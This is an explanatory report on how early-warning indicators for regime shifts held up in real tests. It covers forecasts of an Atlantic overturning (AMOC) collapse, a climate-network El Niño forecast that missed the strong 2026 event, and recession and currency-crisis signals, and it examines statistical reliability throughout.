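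When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to the same proxy in another data set, ERSSTv5, the predicted collapse date moved from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other proxies, it moved beyond the year 4700. A third data set comes in 200 versions that reflect measurement uncertainty, and for some proxies the method predicted no collapse in almost a quarter of them. Their full range was 2050 to infinity, which is too wide to be useful.

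They object to converting the warning into a date, which requires many more assumptions, but not to the warning itself. In 2021 one of them, Niklas Boers, reported signs of slowing in the AMOC, and the team say the slowing remains significant when they allow for uncertainty in the data.

In the preprint *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, replaced the equation with one that allows either a collapse or a smooth decline. The new equation fitted the proxy at least as well, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and it predicted continued weakening without a collapse. They then applied the original method to 1,000 records simulated from this smooth version. It typically predicted a collapse in the middle of this century, although the simulated system has none. The proxy therefore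 cannot show which equation is right, and only the original implies a collapse.

Morr and colleagues also checked the confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true date in at least 95% of simulated records, whatever that date is. In simulations with a collapse in 3924, the original code's intervals almost never contained that date. This case is extreme, and the problem seems to shrink for dates near 2065. But when the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended by 2109. The interval is narrow largely because the method penalises small values of A. Without the penalty, the original code gives 2042–2834, and Morr and colleagues' improved version gives 2042–5108.

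Morr and colleagues also found two errors in the proxy that cast doubt on the warning as well as the date. The proxy included areas covered by sea ice, and its average weighted some areas incorrectly. When the researchers corrected both errors, the rise in variance and autocorrelation was no longer significant by the original test. This result does not refute the evidence of slowing from other proxies.

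Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen do not appear to have published a formal reply. Their 2025 correction covers only coding errors. In the original paper, they acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if their equation was wrong and that the AMOC might collapse only partially. They still expressed high confidence in a collapse as early as mid-century, which the interval alone cannot justify.

### Slowing without a threshold

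Even a real slowing does not necessarily mean that a collapse is coming. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) ran a simple model of the AMOC twice, slowly adding fresh water each time. The circulation collapsed at a threshold when the salt feedback was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance, autocorrelation and a third measure of slowing rose significantly in both runs.

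Rietkerk and colleagues also produced false signals from pure noise. When they filled the gaps in a record whose measurements became more frequent over time, the variance rose but the autocorrelation fell. When they averaged a growing number of records, the autocorrelation rose but the variance fell. Requiring both to rise would prevent these two false alarms, but both did rise in another example, where an instrument that registered only values above a certain level measured a noisy signal with a late upward trend.

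### Simulated collapses as test data

No one has observed a collapse of the AMOC, so researchers test warnings on collapses in climate models. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen suggested trying their method on simulations in which conditions change steadily.

van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, describe a suitable collapse in the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a detailed global climate model. Fresh water entered the North Atlantic at a rate that rose very slowly for 2,200 simulated years and then fell for another 2,200. The AMOC collapsed in year 1758, when the inflow was about 0.53 million cubic metres per second. It recovered only after the inflow had dropped to about 0.08 million, a much larger gap than the one between Lake Veluwe's two phosphorus levels.

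Attempts to date this simulated collapse in advance were discouraging. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) extrapolated trends from a line across the Atlantic at 34°S, which gave a useful date only with data from about model year 1300 onwards. The estimate from temperatures was model year 1959, two centuries late. Ben-Yami and colleagues cite another test in a complex climate model, in which the maximum-likelihood method failed on most 150-year stretches of data, about the length of the real temperature record.

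Critical slowing down appears in some simulations but not others. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports rising autocorrelation and variance in a different climate model. The signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and their significance varied with latitude. In the CESM run, by contrast, the variance and autocorrelation of the AMOC's strength fell as the collapse approached.

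### Herrera-Marín's registered test

The strictest test so far on the CESM collapse is in a single-author preprint, *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, July 2026). Herrera-Marín published timestamped rules before each main evaluation and recorded every later change. The timestamps show that he did not adjust the registered rules to improve the results, but he could have looked at the simulations beforehand because they were already in public archives. He also ran the tests himself.

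He set the warning thresholds using the first 400 years of the run, when little fresh water had been added and the AMOC was far from collapse. He allowed a sustained false alarm in at most 5% of centuries in this control period. Each indicator could use only data from before the date of the warning.

Autocorrelation needed to exceed 0.519 to give a warning. Over the next 1,357 years it never rose above 0.48, and it became negative in the last decades before the collapse. Variance crossed its threshold, but too briefly to count. Fast change probably doesn't explain this failure, because the fresh water increased over many centuries. Clarke and colleagues estimated the ratio of response time to the time over which conditions change, assuming a 50-year change. Stretching that change to 1,758 years lowers the ratio to between 0.01 and 0.17, mostly below the limit of 0.1 for skill.

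He also tested an indicator that van Westen and colleagues had derived from the salt feedback. It measures how much fresh water the overturning carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, and reaches a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. A forecaster watching the indicator cannot know whether a lower value is still to come. Herrera-Marín's rule raised an alarm once the indicator had stayed clearly above its lowest value so far for three years, and withdrew the alarm if the indicator later fell below that value. The final alarm came 29 years before the collapse, after 45 earlier alarms had been withdrawn.

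A forecaster would have had little reason to trust the 46th alarm more than the previous 45. Herrera-Marín notes that many of the retractions were just updates to the minimum. A more patient rule might have needed fewer retractions, but it would also have given its final warning later.

His own indicator extends the one-line model of critical slowing down, which relies only on the current reading. It uses eight measurements of the overturning at different depths, the known inflow of fresh water, and fading averages of the past over periods of 1 to 30 years. He then uses the fitted model to calculate the share of the slowest-fading disturbance that remains after a year. When this share reaches 1, the fitted system no longer recovers.

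The registered version used the settings that best predicted the following year. It gave some brief signals but no valid alarm. The standard indicators had given no valid alarm either, so the registered comparison with them was inconclusive.

Herrera-Marín then looked at all 24 combinations of settings he had tried. The share of combinations past their individual thresholds, averaged over the previous 50 years, stayed high for the last century before the collapse. This average peaked at 0.45 in the control period, so he set the alarm threshold at 0.46. This rule raised an alarm in year 1681, 77 years before the collapse. He labels the result exploratory because he chose the 50-year average after seeing how the registered rules had performed. The lack of false alarms in the control period is also not evidence that the rule works, because he set the threshold just high enough to avoid them.

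### The blind test on the recovery

He next froze this indicator, including its threshold, and applied it to the part of the run in which the fresh water decreased and the AMOC recovered. To pass, the indicator had to have an alarm active when the recovery came, and no earlier alarm could have expired before then. The frozen procedure dated the recovery to year 4143. The indicator gave four alarms, in 2761–2811, 3191–3251, 3501–4131 and 4211–4321. None was active in 4143, so the indicator failed.

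Herrera-Marín later argued that the failure was largely due to how he had dated the recovery. The circulation had already begun to strengthen by about 4100. He tried 15 definitions of the recovery's start, and the long third alarm was active at that point under all of them. In his view, that alarm correctly showed that the collapsed state was close to its threshold for centuries, and it ended because the AMOC had left that state.

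This explanation is plausible, but he chose the 15 definitions after seeing the data, and he leaves the registered verdict unchanged. Even with the earlier date, the indicator would have failed, because the alarms of 2761 and 3191 had expired long before then. He accepts that both were false alarms. The alarm was also on for 45% of the period, so one switched on at random for the same share of the time would have had a 45% chance of catching the recovery.

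### The follow-up runs

A second registered test used nine more simulations and a new control run. The only data available for these were yearly values of the AMOC's strength, so Herrera-Marín froze a reduced version of the indicator and reset its thresholds on the new control run. In five simulations, the inflow of fresh water stayed at the level it had reached in a given year of the original run, so any collapse was due to chance. In the other four, greenhouse gases increased. He dated each collapse to the point where the AMOC first stayed well below its normal range for five years.

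| Runs | Outcome | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| New control run | No collapse | None |
| Fresh water fixed at year 1500 and year 1550 levels | No collapse | None |
| Fresh water fixed at year 1600 and year 1650 levels | Both collapsed | None |
| Fresh water fixed at year 1700 level | Collapsed | Record too short to score |
| Rising greenhouse gases, from year 600 conditions | Both collapsed | 34 and 35 years ahead |
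| Rising greenhouse gases, from year 1500 conditions | Both collapsed | 10 and 8 years ahead |

The indicator passed the registered test on the four forced collapses but failed the one on the fixed-inflow runs. In theory, collapses that occur by chance should give little warning, but they still count as misses.

The four successes include only three separate alarms, because the two runs started from year 600 conditions are identical until they diverge, and the alarm came in that shared part. The lack of an alarm in the control run is also weak evidence, because that run was used to set the thresholds. Herrera-Marín calculates that, with four hits and three runs without alarms, the true hit rate could be as low as 0.40 and the false-alarm rate as high as 0.71. With three hits and two runs without alarms, the same method gives 0.29 and 0.84.

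The follow-up also provides little evidence about the 77-year warning, because its four successes came from a version of the indicator based on the AMOC's strength alone. When Herrera-Marín applied that version to the original collapse, it gave no alarm. He uses this to explain why it missed the chance collapses, since the signal seems to lie in the circulation's vertical structure.

A simpler model without the fading averages gave warnings 79 and 80 years ahead in the two runs started from year 600 conditions, much earlier than his indicator did. It gave no warning in the two runs started from year 1500 conditions. So the fading averages may help in some cases, but two runs are weak evidence.

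The full indicator would be hard to use on the real ocean because it relies on knowing the inflow of fresh water. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had avoided using the real inflow because estimates of river runoff, melting ice and water from the Arctic are too uncertain. When Herrera-Marín removed the inflow information from the indicator, the alarm came in year 961, almost 800 years before the collapse.

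### Whether the ocean would shift as the model does

All of Herrera-Marín's tests use CESM, so they apply to the real AMOC only if it would collapse in much the same way as the model's. The long CESM run may differ from global warming in both speed and cause. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) report in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* that the trigger is mainly heat. Where surface water mixes down into the deep ocean, they find that warming changes the flow of heat at the surface at least ten times as much as the flow of fresh water. In the simulations they describe, this deep mixing stops within 20 to 30 years, and the deep part of the circulation shuts down over 50 to 100 years. An indicator that works well for a slow build-up of fresh water may not work in those conditions.

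Climate model results also differ on whether the circulation will collapse abruptly. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in the latest generation of models, but had less confidence in this finding than in earlier assessments. Rietkerk and colleagues report that abrupt shifts in parts of the climate appear in only a minority of complex models, mostly with very high emissions. But Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks report that the deep circulation shut down in every model that simulated the highest-emission scenario to 2300. The results therefore differ partly because some simulations run further into the future.

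It is also unclear whether these shutdowns are the kind of shift that slowing recovery should precede. A weak, shallow circulation remains after them, and Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks say nobody can yet tell whether it is a stable state or one from which the AMOC could recover. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether simulated collapses are shifts between two stable states or temporary responses.

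Researchers even disagree about whether models make the AMOC too stable or too unstable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks raise the possibility, without claiming that it is likely, that the AMOC collapses too easily in models, since direct measurements show no clear decline and some models react too strongly to greenhouse gases. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that models make the AMOC too stable, because they match the observed slowing only when warming exceeds the Paris Agreement's goal. This argument assumes that the observed slowing measures the AMOC's stability, so it cannot also be evidence that slowing is a reliable warning.

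Researchers could apply Herrera-Marín's published rules to other models, including some in which the AMOC weakens without collapsing, since his tests include few such negative cases. An indicator that distinguished collapse from weakening in these models would be more credible than one that worked only in CESM, but the result would still depend on at least one of the models behaving like the real ocean.

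## What happened when a validated El Niño indicator was run forward?

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that brings floods to some regions and droughts to others. It typically comes every two to seven years and lasts nine to twelve months, according to *El Niño set to become very strong*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). El Niño is a regime shift only in a loose sense, because it ends within a year or so. But its onset is abrupt, and forecasts issued every year soon form a record that can be scored, which is impossible for a collapse of the AMOC.

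The traditional measure is the Oceanic Niño Index (ONI), published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It is the three-month average of how far sea-surface temperature is above or below normal in the Niño 3.4 region, a stretch of the equatorial Pacific. An El Niño is under way when the ONI is at least 0.5°C for five overlapping three-month periods in a row.

Most forecasts made before the northern spring are unreliable, a problem known as the spring predictability barrier. *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* (Ludescher, Meng and colleagues, 2026) puts the reliable warning time of operational forecasts at about six months. It uses two indicators that are supposed to give about a year's warning.

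### The climate network

The first indicator, which Josef Ludescher and others published in 2013, measures how closely temperatures in the El Niño region follow those in the rest of the tropical Pacific. It uses 14 points inside the region and 193 outside it, which makes 2,702 pairs with one point in each group. For each pair, the researchers correlate the two records of daily air temperature, after removing the seasonal cycle, with delays of 0 to 200 days between them. They then calculate

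link strength = (highest correlation − average correlation) / standard deviation

The peak, average and standard deviation are all taken across the different delays, ignoring the sign of the correlation. If the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a peak of 0.25 is three standard deviations above the average, which gives a link strength of 3. A pair can therefore have a strong link even if its highest correlation is modest, as long as one delay stands out from the others.

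The indicator is the average link strength over all pairs. It usually rises in the year before an El Niño and falls once the event begins. The developers interpret the rise as a sign that distant parts of the Pacific have begun to act together.

The original rule has only one fitted number, the threshold for an alarm. The developers chose it using data from 1950–1980, for which thresholds between 2.815 and 2.834 gave the best forecasts. If the average link strength rises through the threshold while the latest ONI is below 0.5°C, the rule predicts that an El Niño will begin in the next calendar year. Otherwise it predicts that none will. In hindcasts for 1981–2011, 75% of the alarms and 86% of the forecasts of no El Niño were correct.

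The developers did not treat those hindcasts as conclusive, pointing out that a method that failed on 1981–2011 would probably never have been published. They have issued real-time forecasts since 2011.

The indicator has little or no skill in climate model simulations. Ludescher and colleagues suspect that the models misrepresent how air and sea interact, which might also explain why the models forecast poorly across the spring barrier. But the indicator would also fail in the models if its success on past data were partly a coincidence, so the real-time forecasts are the best evidence that it works.

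### Thirteen correct forecasts out of fourteen

From 2012 to 2025, the network made 14 real-time forecasts, and 13 were correct. It gave alarms for 2014, 2018, 2020 and 2023. An El Niño began in each of those years except 2020, and none began in a year without an alarm.

Ludescher and colleagues compare this record with random guessing. El Niños began in 12 of the 45 years from 1981 to 2025, so suppose someone predicts one each year with probability q = 12/45, or 0.267. In the test period, 3 years had an onset and 11 did not. The chance of a perfect record is q³(1 − q)¹¹, and the chance of a record with one false alarm and no misses is 11q⁴(1 − q)¹⁰. Together they give

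p = 0.0006 + 0.0025 = 0.0031

which matches the published value of about 0.003.

Random guessing is a weak baseline. Predicting "no El Niño" every year would have been right 11 times out of 14, but would never have given a warning. A stronger baseline for guessing uses the fact that, since 1981, no new El Niño has begun in a year that started with one under way. The developers tested the first 12 forecasts against this baseline and obtained a p-value of 0.015, compared with 0.005 for plain guessing. Extending the same calculation to all 14 forecasts gives about 0.010, so the record still looks better than chance.

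The scoring also depends on what counts as a new event. The network gave no alarm for 2015, and the developers count this as correct because the El Niño that began in 2014 had not ended. That El Niño became one of the strongest on record the following winter. This definition of a new event is standard, but a fishing fleet or a relief agency might have felt misled by the lack of an alarm.

In December 2022 the developers tightened the rule so that an alarm stands only if the ONI stays below 0.5°C for the rest of the calendar year. Under the original rule, the network gave 13 alarms between 1981 and 2025, of which 9 were correct. The new rule removes the four false alarms (1994, 2004, 2019 and 2023) and keeps the nine correct ones.

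Three of those four false alarms had already happened when the developers changed the rule, so removing them is no evidence that the new rule works. The fourth is better evidence, because the network crossed its threshold in January 2023, after the change. The new rule cancelled that alarm when an El Niño began in May, and no new El Niño followed in 2024.

The score of 13 out of 14 combines forecasts made under both rules. The old rule alone would have scored 12 and the new rule 14. The combined score is the fairest of the three because it counts what the developers published at the time. But only the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 tested the new rule alone on new data, and both were forecasts of no El Niño.

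### The forecasts for 2026

At the end of 2025 the average link strength was below the threshold, so the forecast was for no El Niño in 2026. Under the new rule, 32 of the network's 35 forecasts of no El Niño since 1981 had been correct, and Ludescher and colleagues therefore gave this one a 91.4% probability of being correct.

That probability was too high for a year like 2026, which began with the Pacific slightly cooler than normal. Fourteen of the 35 forecasts were for years that began with an El Niño already under way, when a new one was unlikely to start. Of the other 21 forecasts, 18 were correct, or 86%, which implies a 14% chance of El Niño instead of 8.6%. This estimate is uncertain, because three misses in 21 are compatible with a true chance between about 3% and 36%.

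The result also depended on the data set. The network normally uses a US reconstruction of past weather. When Ludescher and colleagues applied it to a European one, ERA5, the link strength reached 2.793 at the end of 2025. The thresholds that work best on ERA5 range from 2.792 to 2.810, so the link strength had crossed the lowest but not the others. The chance of El Niño was 81% if that counted as an alarm and 19% if it did not. The ERA5 version is less well tested, because they chose its thresholds using all the data from 1950 to 2025. They kept the original version for their main forecast but published the discrepancy before the outcome was known.

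Their second indicator, System Sample Entropy, measures disorder in the temperatures of the Niño 3.4 region. The researchers look for pairs of 30-day stretches, at 22 points, in which temperatures behaved similarly. They then count how many pairs remain similar over the next 30 days:

entropy = −ln(pairs that remain similar / all similar pairs)

If half of the pairs remain similar, the entropy is 0.69. The value for 2025 was 1.60, which means about 20% of pairs remained similar. An El Niño forecast requires an ONI below 0.5°C in December and an entropy above 1.50, which means fewer than about 22% of pairs remain similar.

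In hindcasts, the entropy in the year before an El Niño had a correlation of about 0.90 with the size of the event. The researchers therefore use a straight line fitted to past events to forecast the ONI from entropy. For 2026, the forecast was a weak El Niño of 0.84 ± 0.36°C. Because 10 of the method's 14 earlier El Niño predictions had been right, they put the probability of an El Niño at 71.4%.

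The two indicators had disagreed in this way six times since 1984. An El Niño had followed twice, in 2004 and 2006. To combine the forecasts, Ludescher and colleagues used Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(2 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 37.5%

The combined forecast rests on only six cases and hardly differs from the base rate, which uses neither indicator. Between 1982 and 2025, El Niños began in 12 (40%) of the 30 years that did not start with one under way. NOAA's January 2026 forecast gave a 61% chance of El Niño conditions in August–October, the latest season it covered.

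### A very strong El Niño

The Pacific warmed quickly. On 14 May, the *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) from NOAA's Climate Prediction Center gave an 82% chance that El Niño would emerge in May–July. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) described a very strong El Niño that had reached "exceptional intensity" in August–October.

On 3 December, when temperatures had not yet peaked, WMO called this El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950, according to The Straits Times' *Supersized El Niño to persist into 2027, prolonging extreme weather risk* (2026). Dixon (2026), in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño*, quotes WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, making the same claim.

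NOAA's figures confirm that the event was very strong, but whether it was a record depends on the index. In February 2026 NOAA adopted the Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI), which the Climate Prediction Center now uses for official monitoring, according to its *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*. The RONI subtracts the average warming of the whole tropical ocean, which would otherwise make recent El Niños look stronger than older ones, and rescales the result.

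The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026) compares the two indices at the same point in earlier events:

| August–October | ONI | RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2.04°C | 2.07°C |
| 2015 | 2.02°C | 1.80°C |
| 2026 | 2.46°C | 1.97°C |

The 2026 event was well ahead of both earlier events on the ONI but slightly behind 1997 on the RONI, and NOAA had not declared a record by 10 November. The highest RONI on record is 2.40°C, from the winter of 1982–83. NOAA's *El Niño Index Dashboard* later listed a RONI of 2.16°C, below that peak. WMO therefore seems to have ranked the event using temperatures without the RONI's subtraction.

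Even in autumn, forecasters were unsure how strong the event would become. NOAA's threshold for a historic event is a three-month RONI of at least 2.5°C. In October, NOAA's *El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Conditions and Alerts* put the chance of reaching that threshold in October–December at 83%. On 12 November, NOAA cut the figure to about 60%, according to Diario Huarpe's *El Niño sigue creciendo y la NOAA advierte que podría romper récords* (2026).

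None of this affects the yes-or-no forecasts. Null's table in *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* shows the RONI rising from −0.8°C in January–March to 2.0°C in August–October. The RONI was at least 0.5°C in five consecutive periods, so the event also counts as an El Niño on the stricter of the two indices.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability. For one forecast it is

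Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: a certain and correct forecast scores 0, and a certain and wrong one scores 1. A forecaster cannot expect to improve her score by exaggerating. If she believes the true chance is q, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

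The table gives the scores for 2026, and what they would have been without an El Niño.

| Forecast | Chance of El Niño | Actual score | Score if none had come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 71.4% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Both combined | 37.5% | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| NOAA, January | 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Base rate, all years | 27% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Base rate, years that start without El Niño | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

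The network did worst and the entropy indicator did best. The combined forecast beat the base rate for all years, but not the base rate for years that start without an El Niño, which is the more relevant comparison. NOAA's figure is not strictly comparable because it was for August–October, while the combined forecast was for November–January.

One year is also far too little to rank the forecasters, because the order would have been reversed without an El Niño. If the correct probability were 61% every year, and NOAA and the network's developers kept forecasting 61% and 37.5%, the gap between their average scores would take about 70 years to reach twice its standard error.

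The entropy indicator did well at predicting whether an El Niño would occur but badly underestimated its size. Ludescher and colleagues forecast the ONI, which had already reached 2.46°C in August–October, 1.62°C above their forecast and 4.5 times the stated error margin. Their previous El Niño forecast, for 2023, was also too low, at 1.49 ± 0.37°C against an actual peak of 2.0°C, but that error was only 1.4 times the margin.

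If the errors followed a normal distribution with the stated margin, one this large and in this direction would occur about once in 300,000 forecasts. It's much more likely that the margin was too small. The correlation of 0.90 means that the line accounted for 81% of the variation in size among past events, but it doesn't measure how well the line predicts new ones. Ludescher and colleagues had also chosen the settings that gave the best forecasts of past El Niños, and fitted the line only to the ten events that the method had predicted correctly. This excluded the El Niño of 2009–10, which the method had missed, so the margin probably understates the errors to expect.

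A separate forecast of where the El Niño would be centred seems to have been right. Ludescher and colleagues gave a 76.9% chance that any El Niño in 2026 would be centred in the eastern Pacific. NOAA reported that in October the sea was 3.38°C warmer than normal in an eastern region and 1.62°C warmer in a western one. In February, Ludescher and colleagues had noted that eastern El Niños tend to be stronger, which fitted poorly with their forecast of a weak one.

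### What one miss changes

The network's real-time forecasts have now been right in 13 of 15 years. They correctly predicted three of the four El Niños and gave one false alarm in the other 11 years. Always predicting "no El Niño" would have been right in 11 of the 15 years.

The miss weakens the statistical case for the network but does not eliminate it. The developers' method ranks records by their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. By that method, the p-value against random guessing rises from 0.003 to about 0.013. Against the cleverer guesser, it rises from about 0.010 to 0.04, which is only just significant at the usual 5% level.

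The change in skill looks larger. If each forecast counts as 0% or 100%, the average Brier score up to 2025 was 0.07, compared with 0.17 for a constant forecast of 27%, which gives a skill of 0.58. Including 2026 lowers the skill by almost half, to 0.32. Because one year can change the result this much, the record was too imprecise to support a claim of 93% accuracy even before 2026.

The miss also does not refute the stated probability. The forecast gave a 91.4% chance of no El Niño in 2026, which did not rule one out. The network had issued 11 real-time forecasts of no El Niño, and at 91.4% each, about one of them should have been wrong. This was the first miss. The network had also missed 3 of 9 events in the hindcasts for 1981–2011, so nobody should have expected it to catch every El Niño.

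Still, the network missed one of the strongest El Niños in the record. Users might not have expected this, because two of the three earlier misses, in 2004 and 2006, were weak El Niños. The Brier score does not account for an El Niño's strength, so it does not reflect how much more this miss would harm a government that had relied on the forecast.

One failure is also not enough to show why the indicator failed. It may have been bad luck, the US data may be worse than ERA5, or the relationship may have changed as the ocean warmed. The ERA5 version had come close to giving an alarm, but it missed 11 of 24 El Niños in hindcasts for 1950–2025 and would need a new run of real-time forecasts before anyone could trust it as a replacement. If the developers change the rule again, they should restart the count.

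### Operational models in real time

The official forecasts did better than the network in 2026, but they have been wrong in other years. In August 2012 the official consensus gave a 75% chance of El Niño conditions at the end of the year, and none developed. The network had correctly given no alarm in 2011. In spring 2017 most models predicted an El Niño that never came, and the network was right again. Climate models failed to predict even the direction of change in half of the eight springs from 2011 to 2018.

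Ludescher and colleagues cite evidence that spring forecasts often give false alarms even when more than 75% of the simulations agree. One reason may be that the models tend to continue the recent trend, predicting warming after warming and cooling after cooling.

Real-time skill can also fall below earlier results without any overfitting. In 2012 Anthony Barnston and colleagues evaluated real-time forecasts from 20 models for 2002–2011 and found somewhat lower skill than less advanced models had in the 1980s and 1990s. Hindcasts covering 1981–2011 suggested that the later period was harder to predict, and after allowing for this, the newer forecasts were slightly better. A fair comparison between the network and the operational models would therefore need probabilities from both for the same years, season and lead time.

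## How have indicators of recessions and financial crises done after publication?

Economic indicators often stay in use for decades, so some can be tested on recessions and crises that happened after they were designed. The best-known indicator of American recessions is the slope of the yield curve, which is the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month government bills. The slope is usually positive. When it turns negative, economists say the curve has inverted.

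Estrella and Mishkin (1998), in *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, compared the slope with 26 other series, including share prices, the money supply and indexes built by other economists. Their data ran from 1959 to early 1995, a period with six recessions. For each series they fitted

P(recession in k quarters) = F(a + b × current value)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. From 1971 onwards they also made hindcasts, refitting the equation each quarter on the data up to that point. Their score compares how probable the model made the actual sequence of recessions with how probable a constant forecast made it. It works like a skill score with the constant as the reference.

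| Predictor | Quarters ahead | Fitted to all the data | Hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield curve | 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Yield curve | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Yield curve | 5 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Yield curve and recent growth | 4 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Corporate minus government short-term rate | 1 | 0.10 | below 0 |

The gap between corporate and government short-term rates was a statistically significant predictor over the whole period, but its hindcasts were worse than a constant forecast at every horizon. The yield curve scored as well in hindcasts four quarters ahead as it did over the whole period, and adding recent economic growth as a second predictor made its hindcasts worse.

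These hindcasts were not a completely fair test. Other economists had already identified the slope of the yield curve as a predictor in the late 1980s, using most of the same recessions, and only four recessions began after 1970. Estrella and Mishkin also let their equations use the official recession dates immediately, although they mention that these dates can take a year or more to appear. In a more independent check, they applied the equation to older data from 1953–1959, and the score peaked at 0.19, which is lower but still positive.

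### The recession of 1990

In 1989, James Stock and Mark Watson published an index of leading indicators that combined seven series, with several lags of each. It missed the recession that began the following year. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1992), they examined 45 indicators and found that almost all had failed too. The few that had worked in 1990 had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, so forecasters had no good reason to prefer them in advance.

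The two teams disagree about why the index did poorly in 1990. Stock and Watson blame their use of financial variables, because monetary policy had not been especially tight before that recession. Estrella and Mishkin blame overfitting, and point out that the yield curve alone did better than the index. Both explanations could be partly right, because the yield curve's signal was also weaker in 1990 than before some earlier recessions. Share prices improved many of Estrella and Mishkin's hindcasts, but they had produced a false alarm after the crash of 1987.

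### The false alarms of 2022–2024

After Estrella and Mishkin's paper, the yield curve inverted before the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. It also inverted in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. That counts as a correct prediction under any mechanical scoring rule, but bond traders in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic.

The next inversion lasted from late 2022 until late 2024 and was unusually deep. In spring 2023 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which runs a version of the model, put the chance of a recession a year later at about 70%. No recession began in 2023 or 2024, and the economy grew again in 2025. A recession in late 2026 would come too late to count as a correct forecast, because Estrella and Mishkin found no skill beyond six quarters, and six quarters from the end of 2024 is mid-2026.

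One failure does not refute a 70% forecast. The two years of inversion produced many monthly forecasts, but they amount to little more than one test, so the record after publication is two clear hits, one lucky hit and one false alarm. This record is too short to show that the indicator has stopped working, but the false alarm disproves the popular claim that an inversion always means recession.

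A plausible explanation for the failure is that investors expected inflation to fall. Estrella and Mishkin note that the slope reflects expected inflation as well as expected growth. Inflation was very high in 2022, and the expected fall could have pulled long-term rates below short-term ones without any recession in prospect. But this explanation came after the event. To use it in future, a forecaster would have to write down beforehand how much of an inversion to attribute to falling inflation.

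The Sahm rule gave a second false alarm. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. The rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The signal usually comes a few months after a recession has begun, so the rule detects recessions early but does not forecast them.

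Sahm based her rule on seven recessions, from 1970 to 2009. The rule then correctly signaled the recession of 2020, but unemployment rose by about ten points in a month, so any rule would have done so. In July 2024, the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13%, up from a low of 3.60% a year earlier. The difference of 0.53 points triggered the rule, but there was no recession. Sahm had cautioned that the signal might be misleading, because unemployment was rising partly as immigrants and other new workers looked for jobs, and less because firms were laying people off. The rule cannot distinguish between these causes because it only checks whether the rise in unemployment passes a fixed threshold.

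### Currency crises

In the late 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart built a warning system for currency crises, in which a country's currency falls sharply or its central bank loses much of its foreign reserves defending it. They tracked 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). Each one gives a signal when it passes a threshold, and a signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. They set each threshold to minimise

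noise-to-signal ratio = (share of calm months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

An indicator's score is the rate at which it gives signals in calm periods divided by the rate before crises, so a useless indicator scores 1. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) obtained 0.25 for an overvalued exchange rate, which gave signals four times as often before crises as in calm periods. Falling share prices scored 1.59, so they gave signals more often in calm periods than before crises. The system adds up the active signals, giving more weight to indicators with lower ratios, and converts the total into a probability of crisis.

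The results were hard to reproduce even for the same countries and years. Kaminsky and her colleagues had found 12 useful indicators, but Berg and Pattillo found only eight. They also failed to match 14 of the 76 crisis dates. Small revisions to the published statistics may explain part of the difference.

Berg and Pattillo then asked how well the system would have warned of the Asian crisis, which began in Thailand in July 1997. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995, so the last 24-month warning window ended shortly before the crisis began. They tested the system on 23 countries over the 20 months after April 1995 and counted a crisis probability above 25% as a warning.

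| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 31 | 52 |
| **No warning** | 91 | 286 |

The hit rate was 25% and the false-alarm rate 15%. The chance of a crisis was 27% overall and 37% after a warning. Berg and Pattillo report that the system did better than guessing, with a p-value of 0.014. But their test treats all 460 country-months as independent, although consecutive months in one country mostly refer to the same crisis and several of the crises spread from one country to the next. The true p-value must therefore be larger, possibly much larger.

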